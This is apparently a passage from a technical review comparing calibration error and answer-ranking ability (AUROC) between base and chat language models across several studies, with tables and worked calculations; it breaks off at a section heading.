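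## How much calibration error rises from base to chat models

Developers of open models often publish both the base model and the chat model they made from it, so other researchers can ask both the same questions and compare their expected calibration error (ECE). In most such comparisons the chat model's ECE is higher, often several times higher. The size of the rise varies widely, and on one task several chat models had lower ECE than their base models.

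### GPT-4 and the limit that accuracy sets

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The figure gives no AUROC for either version. OpenAI also found that the two versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams, so a loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise in ECE.

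An ECE of 0.074 sounds small, but it had little room to be larger. OpenAI scored the probability of every letter, so each question contributed four data points. Suppose a model puts all of its probability on one letter each time and is right on a share a of the questions. The chosen letters have confidence 1 and accuracy a, a gap of 1 − a. The other letters have confidence 0, but (1 − a)/3 of them are right. A quarter of the data points are chosen letters, so

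ECE over all options = ¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU with five example questions in the prompt. At that accuracy, a completely certain model would have an ECE of 0.068. Post-trained GPT-4 may have been about as overconfident as its accuracy allowed, though the comparison is rough because the subset may have been harder than the full test. Scoring only the chosen letter doubles the limit on ECE to the error rate, 1 − a.

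Few developers have published calibration results as OpenAI did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the nine as examples, not a complete survey. Outside researchers can't compare base and chat versions when the base model is private, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

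### Six open-weight pairs on MMLU

A chat model has had more training than its base model, and researchers usually also test it with a chat template around the prompt. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models on MMLU with a plain prompt, then tested each chat version with the same prompt, first without the template and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template | Error rate, chat with template |
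|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

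ECE rose in all six pairs. It averaged 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the chat models without the template, and 0.220 for the chat models with it. Training therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the rise and the template for the rest. Accuracy also rose in every pair, which alone would have lowered the maximum possible overconfidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options, as OpenAI's does, but their published numbers fit a score for the chosen answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B is right 58.1% of the time. If it were completely certain of every answer, its ECE and Brier score would each be 0.209 over all options, or 0.419 over chosen answers. The published ECE is 0.421 and the published Brier score is 0.416. The comparison of base and chat models still holds if the same method produced every row. But GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is not on the same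 scale, and scoring only its chosen answers might roughly double it.

On that reading, the last column is the ECE a model would have if it were certain of every answer. Both Gemma models come very close to this limit. The 27B model's ECE is much lower than the 4B model's mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, not because it is less confident. The two Llama models reach only about half of the limit, and the Qwen models reach between 80% and 90%. How close a model comes to the limit therefore depends more on its family than on its size, which suggests that the developer's training recipe matters.

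### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with three methods that ask for confidence directly. Each method showed the model a question with one of its four options as the proposed answer. The first asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The second asked for a percentage, and the third asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and a model that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75.

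| Method | Average ECE, base | Average ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The chat model had the higher ECE in all 18 comparisons. But the base models also scored poorly when they stated their confidence as percentages or phrases, so their reputation for good calibration applies only to their probabilities. The template had no consistent effect on ECE. When confidence was measured as the probability of "true", adding the template lowered ECE in three of the six chat models.

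A further test changed only the position of the answer, which appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Chat models were more confident when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 0.16 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with an ECE between 0.08 and 0.11 higher. The six open-weight models also showed it on maths word problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options.

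Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if it was confident. The opposite result would have pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. In the MMLU test, however, the model's "own" answers included ones it would not have chosen, because the researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn.

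One recommendation is to move a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This lowers ECE, but lowering any overconfident model's confidence would also reduce ECE, whether or not the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores also remain inconsistent, since confidence in four mutually exclusive options should total 100%. Across the three methods, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% with the answer in the assistant's turn, and from 135% to 243% with it in the user's turn.

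Ownership bias can't explain most of the rise in calibration error in the main MMLU comparison. The models chose a letter before any answer had appeared in the conversation, and most of the rise occurred without a chat template, when the prompt had no assistant turn.

### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to questions without listed options. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

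Pretraining never scores a model on whole answers, so it is not obvious why a base model should have this property. Their explanation starts from the log loss that pretraining minimizes. Take all the questions on which the most common answer has confidence c, and suppose it is right on a share a of them. Now multiply the probability of every response with that meaning by e^τ and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The average loss changes by

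log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident (c < a). Such an adjustment fails to help only when c equals a. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would reduce its loss.

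The next step assumes that pretraining makes every easy correction, and there are partial proofs of this. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first words. That is easy only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer.

This condition can fail when a model uses chain-of-thought, meaning it reasons in writing before it answers, because the answer may depend on reasoning it hasn't done yet. To test the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own final answers to maths problems from the question alone. Calibration error tended to be high where these predictions were poor, which was mainly when the models used chain-of-thought.

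More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many chat models were miscalibrated, and they were typically overconfident.

Base models became underconfident on maths when they used chain-of-thought. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the responses. Chat models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on those problems but overconfident on harder ones. Post-training therefore does not always produce overconfidence, even with the same confidence measure.

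The theory also predicts that preference tuning should harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining and preference methods do not. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this by comparing the base model Mistral 7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The abstract accepted for the 2026 ICLR conference attributes the miscalibration to instruction-tuning procedures in general, but this comparison points more narrowly to preference tuning.

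Fine-tuning on instruction data can also raise ECE without preference tuning. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared Pythia, a family of base models, with Dolly, which another developer made by fine-tuning Pythia on instructions and responses. The models had to classify sentences from medical abstracts as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for the 7B pair and from 0.15 to 0.56 for the 12B pair. This need not contradict the theory, which implies calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Dolly's instruction data probably included few such classification questions.

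None of these four models scored above about 25% on the task, the level of random guessing. Pythia's confidence was mostly between 30% and 35%, not far above its accuracy. Dolly was much more confident but no more accurate, which raised its ECE. A model that is guessing has almost no information about which of its answers are right, so the higher ECE can hardly come from losing that information.

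Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also cite an ECE of 0.49 for a model they count as instruction-tuned, although it is labelled "qwen-7b-base". If the label is correct, the result is an example of a badly overconfident base model, not of harm from instruction tuning.

### Intent classification, where some chat models did better

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models on sorting requests by purpose. Given "Set an alarm for 7am", for example, a model should write a label such as "alarm set". They measured calibration on 500 voice assistant requests with 60 possible labels. The models included eight pairs of base and chat versions.

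| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23% → 34% | 0.074 → 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% → 58% | 0.098 → 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62% → 65% | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 62% | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% → 30% | 0.157 → 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 44% | 0.380 → 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% → 64% | 0.396 → 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65% → 62% | 0.171 → 0.249 |

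Calibration error rose from base to chat model in five pairs and fell in three. With 500 requests, chance could easily produce a change as small as the one for Llama 3.2 1B. The improvements in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are too big to dismiss as chance, and Ganesh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not worsen calibration in general.

Some base models did unusually badly in these results. If a model is never underconfident, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 0.312 and an ECE of 0.396, so it must have been underconfident on at least some answers.

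The way confidence was measured probably explains this. Ganesh and colleagues let each model write its label freely and took the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities. A base model may give much of its probability to other spellings or to text that isn't a label at all, so the exact label it writes has a low probability even if the label is correct. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow the requested format, which would raise that probability and could correct the underconfidence. Ganesh and colleagues also point out that longer labels tend to have lower probabilities.

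A low ECE on this task can also be misleading. Pythia 1.4B, a base model, had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.032, but it was right on only 3% of requests and its confidence was correspondingly low. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE fell by more than half, yet its Brier score rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.160, partly because its accuracy fell. This trade-off would not be visible from ECE alone. Ganesh and colleagues did not test selective prediction and make no recommendation for systems that abstain below a confidence threshold.

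### Task, confidence measure or model

One pair of models, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both the MMLU study and the intent study. From base to chat, ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167 on MMLU but fell from 0.396 to 0.329 on intents. The choice of model can't explain this difference. The studies differ in both task and confidence measure, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the two effects, but the measure seems the more likely cause. The probability of a freely written label depends on how the model spells and formats it, unlike the probability of an option letter in a multiple-choice test. Ganesh and colleagues' data could not show whether this is the cause. A better test would compare the probabilities of the 60 permitted labels with one another, as researchers do with option letters.

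On MMLU, all six chat models had higher ECE than their base models, both by letter probability and by each of the three methods of asking for confidence. The amount of miscalibration varied with the measure. Chain-of-thought had a larger effect in Nakkiran and colleagues' maths tests, where it made well-calibrated base models underconfident.

The change in calibration error also differs between models on the same task and measure. On MMLU, the rise was seven times as large for Gemma 3 4B as for Llama 3.1 70B. On intents, calibration error rose for Mistral 7B and fell for Qwen2.5 7B. These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because developers change the data, training methods and amount of training all at once.

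Results are also mixed for models that take images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured calibration before and after fine-tuning in the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, using questions about pictures. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. But LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a language model already fine-tuned on conversations, so its "before" version is not a base model in the usual sense.

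The evidence that chat training worsens calibration is strongest for short-answer questions when researchers measure confidence by letter probabilities or repeated sampling. In these tests, base models are usually well calibrated and chat models are usually overconfident. On other tasks or measures, the base model can be poorly calibrated, and making it more confident can reduce ECE.

### Why a rise in ECE fits both hypotheses

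None of the text-only comparisons above reports AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came closest to examining discrimination. They plotted chat models' confidence separately for right and wrong options and generally saw no clear separation between the two. But the plot pools all six models and includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training removed a separation that the base models had.

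A low ECE in the base model also doesn't show that the model had much discrimination to lose. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem concerns only calibration, so even the model with constant confidence of 0.75 would satisfy it.

Repeated sampling can hide differences in how a model ranks its answers. If a chat model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.998 and its answer to another 0.9999, the chance that all 50 sampled responses agree is about 90% for the first and over 99% for the second. Most such pairs would therefore tie at 100% confidence.

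Gemma 3 4B had the largest rise in calibration error in the MMLU study, but the chat model's scores are compatible with either perfect discrimination or none. Its accuracy was 58.1%. If it gave a confidence of 0.9999 to each right answer and 0.99 to each wrong one, ECE would be 0.414, the Brier score 0.410 and AUROC 1. If it gave every answer a confidence of exactly 1, ECE and the Brier score would both be 0.419 and AUROC would be 0.5. The published ECE of 0.421 and Brier score of 0.416 are close to the values in both cases.

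## Whether chat models still rank right answers above wrong ones

Accurate chat models usually give higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, some of them far more often than chance. Determining whether they rank their answers as well as their base models did requires a direct comparison. Few researchers have published AUROC for both versions of a model, and their results disagree, partly because the two versions get different questions right.

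### Fourteen chat models on five tests

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) examines whether the probability a chat model assigns to its chosen letter predicts whether the answer is right. The journal article covers 15 models. In an October 2024 preprint, Plaut and colleagues tested 14 and gave an AUROC for each.

The preprint tested 12 open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on 21,407 questions from five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to). Each model answered every question under two prompt wordings, for a total of about 600,000 prompts. Models were instructed to reply with only a letter and a full stop, and the researchers took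 the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. For each model, they calculated AUROC separately for every combination of test and wording, then averaged the ten results. Differences between the five tests therefore can't affect the score, although MMLU itself still pools 57 subjects.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC | Significant results out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 10 |
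| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 10 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 10 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 10 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 6 |
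| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 1 |

The last column counts significant results of the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether an AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Plaut and colleagues ran hundreds of these tests, so they counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.0001. Results met this threshold in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models and in 20 of 40 for the other four.

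A model can pass with a weak ranking. If it gets half of 6,000 questions right, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough. The AUROCs are more informative than whether a model passes, and they range from barely above chance to 0.855.

AUROC rose with accuracy across the 14 models (r = 0.83), while ECE had no clear relation to accuracy (r = −0.21). For the journal version, Plaut and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o, dropped Llama 2 13B and added two Llama 3.1 models. They found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error. Most of the 15 models had confidence above 0.95 even on groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. Plaut and colleagues conclude that, under current training methods, more capable models are likely to rank answers better but unlikely to be better calibrated.

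### Lucky guesses and the weak cases

Some of the link between AUROC and accuracy may come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows an answer and is highly confident, or guesses at random with low confidence. Its known answers all rank above its wrong ones, but its lucky guesses tie with its wrong guesses. If it knows a share k of the answers and its overall accuracy is a, then

AUROC = ½ × (1 + k/a)

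On questions with four options, a model with 30% accuracy answers about 7% correctly without guessing and has an AUROC of 0.61. A model with 80% accuracy answers 73% correctly without guessing and has an AUROC of 0.96. Confidence separates guesses from other answers equally well in both models. The less accurate model has a lower AUROC only because most of its right answers are guesses, and its confidence can't distinguish these from wrong guesses. A more accurate model's higher AUROC is useful in practice, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's confidence identifies guesses better.

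Guessing also helps to explain the poor results on WinoGrande, where the average AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other four tests. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the questions are deliberately misleading. They note that average accuracy was 59.3%, about the same as on the other tests, so WinoGrande was harder only for predicting which answers were correct. But its questions have two options, so 59.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.66 for a two-option test at that accuracy, and 0.88 for HellaSwag, which has four options and an average accuracy of 58.3%. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

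Guessing cannot explain the low AUROCs of SOLAR and Mixtral. SOLAR was as accurate as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its AUROC was 0.599, compared with 0.757 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral was more accurate than both, but its AUROC was only 0.616.

For the open models, Plaut and colleagues also tried ranking answers by the letter's raw logit. The raw logit did better than the probability for only two models, SOLAR (0.652) and Mixtral (0.624). SOLAR's raw logits therefore contained some information about correctness that its probabilities did not. The experiment can't show whether chat training weakened SOLAR's ranking or whether its base model ranked answers just as poorly.

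### Abstaining after 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested whether this ranking is useful by letting each model abstain when its confidence was below a threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2 points. They chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers, which worked almost as well as using half of all the questions. Using only ten gave much worse results.

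| Chat model | Score with a 1-point penalty, always answering → abstaining | Score with a 2-point penalty, always answering → abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 → 73.6 | 60.0 → 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 → 56.8 | 35.2 → 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 → 38.8 | 1.7 → 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.4 → 35.0 | 1.5 → 9.4 |
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 → −1.1 | −112.9 → −2.7 |

Scores are points per 100 questions. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so an accurate model gains little by abstaining. With a 2-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and abstaining helps much more.

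GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR have nearly the same accuracy and score when they always answer. With a 2-point penalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo gains 25 points by abstaining and SOLAR gains only 8, because GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks its answers better. Falcon 7B gains the most, but it doesn't need a good ranking to do so, because a model with a negative score can reach 0 by refusing every question.

These gains required no change to the models' overconfident probabilities.

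### ECE and AUROC across 80 models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured calibration and discrimination in 80 models, most of them chat models. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They prompted each model to write a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They took three confidence scores from each response: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the confidence number the model wrote, and a second model's rating of how confident the wording sounded.

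The correlations between the models' ECE and AUROC rankings were generally low, and close to zero for hedged wording. With token probabilities, for example, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.684. The chat version of Qwen3 30B had a much worse ECE of 0.269 but a better AUROC of 0.733.

In the results for token probabilities, however, models with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC. Qwen3 0.6B had an ECE of 0.579 and an AUROC of 0.570, while Qwen3 32B had 0.149 and 0.688. Larger models are more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence and fewer lucky guesses, so both scores can improve together.

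With hedged wording, some small models had a high AUROC for a different reason. They often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model tended to rate such responses as unconfident. Many of these responses were also wrong, so these failures predicted errors. Qwen3 0.6B answered correctly only a quarter of the time, but it reached an AUROC of 0.763 this way, higher than the 0.723 of Qwen3 14B.

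Plaut and colleagues stored the open models' weights at reduced precision to save computation, a possible weakness of their study. Tao and colleagues found that reduced precision usually worsened AUROC only slightly. For Qwen3 32B, one such method lowered it from 0.688 to 0.676, a drop too small to explain a gap like the one between SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The missing base models

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a language model's information about uncertainty but does not erase it. They found that chat models are overconfident but still rank their answers well, while a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated. Together, these results suggest that chat training damages calibration but not ranking.

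The results rule out complete erasure in the better models, but not partial loss. An AUROC of 0.855 is impossible if the confidence contains no information about correctness. If GPT-4 Turbo's base model had an AUROC of 0.90, though, training would have removed some of the information, and if it had 0.80, training would have added some. Plaut and colleagues tested no base models because they could not get many of them to answer consistently in the required format. Kadavath and colleagues' work doesn't supply the missing comparison because, by Plaut and colleagues' account, it covered a single series of models and measured the calibration of these probabilities but not how well they ranked answers.

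The weaker models are even harder to interpret. Chat tuning could have severely damaged Falcon 7B's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, leaving its AUROC at 0.518, or its base model could already have been guessing on the same questions.

### Why paired AUROCs are hard to compare

Testing the base model as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because the base and chat models make different errors. Their AUROCs can therefore differ even if both models have the same confidence on every question they answer the same way.

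Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Two training runs each turn this model into a chat model that gets 80 right. The first teaches the model 20 answers it was unsure about, and the second corrects 20 confident mistakes.

| Questions | Base model | First chat model | Second chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right, 0.9 | Right, 0.9 | Right, 0.9 |
| 20 | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.9 | Right, 0.9 |
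| 20 | Wrong, 0.4 | Right, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.4 |
| **AUROC** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Neither chat model changed its confidence in any answer it kept from its base model, even though the first appears to have lost all its ability to identify errors and the second appears to have become perfect at it. The first model's remaining errors are the ones its base model couldn't identify either.

Comparing two models with equal accuracy rules out a change in accuracy as the reason for a change in ECE, but the models may still get different questions right. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. ECE based on answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, the Qwen and Mistral models became more confident while their accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage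 points, and ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen and from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral. The paper reports no AUROC, so its results don't show whether confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers.

One remedy is to keep only the questions on which the two models give the same answer, so that both have the same right answers and the same errors. In the example, this removes both the apparent loss and the apparent gain. The base model and the first chat model agree on 80 questions, and each has an AUROC of 0.50 on them. The base model and the second chat model agree on a different 80, and each has an AUROC of 1 on those.

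Proskurina and colleagues used this restriction for another purpose, to compare how varied the models' explanations were. Of their 1,200 common-sense questions, between 904 and 1,104 remained for each pair after they also matched the explanations for length, so the restriction need not discard much data. But it does discard the questions on which training changed the answer, so the comparison misses any case where a chat model replaced a low-confidence right answer with a high-confidence wrong one.

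A second remedy is to give both models the same list of answers or statements and ask each model how likely every item is to be true. Because the labels are fixed, differences in accuracy on the original questions no longer matter, and no items drop out. But a model's confidence in statements it is given may differ from its confidence in an answer it has just chosen, as the ownership bias of chat models suggests.

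A third approach, from psychologists who study confidence in people, adjusts for performance on the task. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes discrimination from metacognitive sensitivity, which takes into account how much information the person or model had to answer the question. One such measure, the M-ratio, compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should do so given task performance. A model that scores poorly only because it is guessing would not look worse on this measure. The adjustment relies on a statistical model of how answers and confidence arise, which may not suit a language model.

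### Pairs scored on their own answers

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, made an early comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They asked both versions 1,000 open-ended questions from each of five datasets. For each question, they sampled ten responses and had GPT-4o-mini rate how consistent an answer was with them. They treated high average consistency as high confidence. This measure is task-specific because it ignores wording and extra detail that don't affect whether the answer is right.

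They report that calibration error rose much less than Tian and colleagues had found in 2023, except on TruthfulQA. Selective prediction was about as good or better after chat training on every dataset. Tian and colleagues had found that it consistently got worse when they measured confidence from token probabilities.

The measure may explain the difference. A chat model can often phrase the same fact in many ways, so its token probabilities can mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the fact. But Tian and colleagues also tested an older model, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the measure.

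Wang and Holmes scored selective prediction by plotting accuracy against the share of questions rejected and measuring the area under the curve. That area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. On TruthfulQA, the chat version's answers were significantly better, which alone could have raised the area. They found no comparable improvement on TriviaQA and SciQ, the two datasets plotted beside it, so a stable area there suggests that the ranking was preserved too.

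Tao and colleagues give AUROC for six pairs of Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro. These are the results for token probabilities:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | AUROC, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5% → 24.8% | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 37.4% → 39.9% | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4B | 52.6% → 52.9% | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
| 8B | 55.6% → 58.7% | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
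| 14B | 59.3% → 63.2% | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
| 30B | 60.4% → 66.2% | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

For token probabilities, ECE rose in all six pairs of base and chat models and AUROC rose in five, so the chat models were worse calibrated but usually better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Tao and colleagues write that post-training lowered ECE for all three kinds of confidence, but their table contradicts this for token probabilities. For written numbers, ECE fell and AUROC rose in all six pairs.

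The AUROCs don't prove that chat training added self-knowledge. The 4B pair is the strongest evidence that it did, because its accuracy barely changed while its AUROC rose by 0.08, but its two versions may have answered different questions correctly. Tao and colleagues also discarded responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, an average of 17% across all models and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3 0.6B. Base models follow formats less reliably, so the two versions in a pair may have been scored on different sets of questions.

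The measure may also favour chat models because it averages over every token in the response, including the explanation. A base model's score can vary with its phrasing and formatting, which have little to do with correctness. Chat training makes responses more uniform, which could remove some of this variation and raise AUROC without changing how well the model separates right letters from wrong ones.

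Changing how a model answers, without more training, can shift its AUROC by as much as the difference within these pairs. The chat versions of Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the 4B model's AUROC from 0.654 to 0.808 and its accuracy from 52.9% to 76.6%.

### Pairs scored on the same statements

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, gave the base and chat versions of each model the same true and false statements, which avoided the problem of the two versions making different errors. They tested 12 pairs from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 48,680 statements covered six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, in eight languages.

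One measure of confidence was the probability of "True" after a prompt asking whether a statement was true or false. Another divided that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which removes the effect of any probability given to other words. A third, called the contrastive factual posterior, compared how likely the model was to produce the statement after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same introduction with "false" in place of "true". This measure did not require the model to answer whether the statement was true.

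| Confidence measure | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat without template | AUROC, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.542 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| Contrastive factual posterior | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |

On all three measures, the chat models were worse on average than their base models at ranking true statements above false ones, though individual pairs among the 12 may have behaved differently. The base models' average AUROCs were 0.16 to 0.28 above chance. Without a chat template, the chat models lost about half of that margin on the first measure, a tenth on the second and a quarter on the third.

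The first measure probably exaggerates the loss. If a chat model tends to begin its reply with some other word, the probability of "True" can vary for reasons unrelated to the statement. The second measure corrects for this and shows the smallest drop, 0.03. That drop is less than twice its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence on its own. The drop of 0.06 in the contrastive measure is about three times its standard error.

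Adding the chat template lowered the chat models' AUROC from 0.751 to 0.550, close to chance. The models can't have permanently lost the information, because they still ranked the statements well without the template. The template also lowered the base models' AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.650, although Srey and colleagues say they included such untypical combinations only for completeness. A researcher who compared a base model without the template to a chat model with it would find a drop of 0.23 and might attribute it all to training, even though most of it came from the template. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison on MMLU, by contrast, the template accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in ECE.

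The contrastive measure also became better calibrated but worse at ranking, with ECE falling from 0.140 for base models to 0.088 for chat models with the template, and AUROC from 0.736 to 0.652. The Brier score hardly changed, from 0.2405 to 0.2409. About half of the statements were true, so a confidence of 0.5 in every statement would give a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE near 0. Brier scores this close to 0.25 suggest that confidence stayed near the middle of the scale, where a low ECE is easy to achieve.

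Five of the Qwen3 sizes that Srey and colleagues tested also appear in Tao and colleagues' comparison, where AUROC usually rose after chat training. The choice of models is therefore probably not the main reason the results disagree. Srey and colleagues' design is the better test of whether training removed information, because it used the same statements and labels for both versions. Tao and colleagues' design is closer to how people use chat models, because it measures the models' confidence in their own answers. The two results are compatible if chat training slightly weakens a model's ability to recognize true statements but makes the probabilities of its written answers better indicate which ones are wrong.

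The comparisons on identical statements therefore support some loss of ranking ability, but much less than the rise in ECE might suggest. They can't show whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning caused the loss, because each pair includes only the model before post-training and after all of it.

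## Experiments that change the training and measure both properties

Researchers can find out which kind of training changes a model's confidence by training several copies of the model on the same questions and varying only the method. Most such experiments that measured both ECE and AUROC started from a chat model, and the same training may affect a base model's confidence differently.

### One chat model trained in three ways

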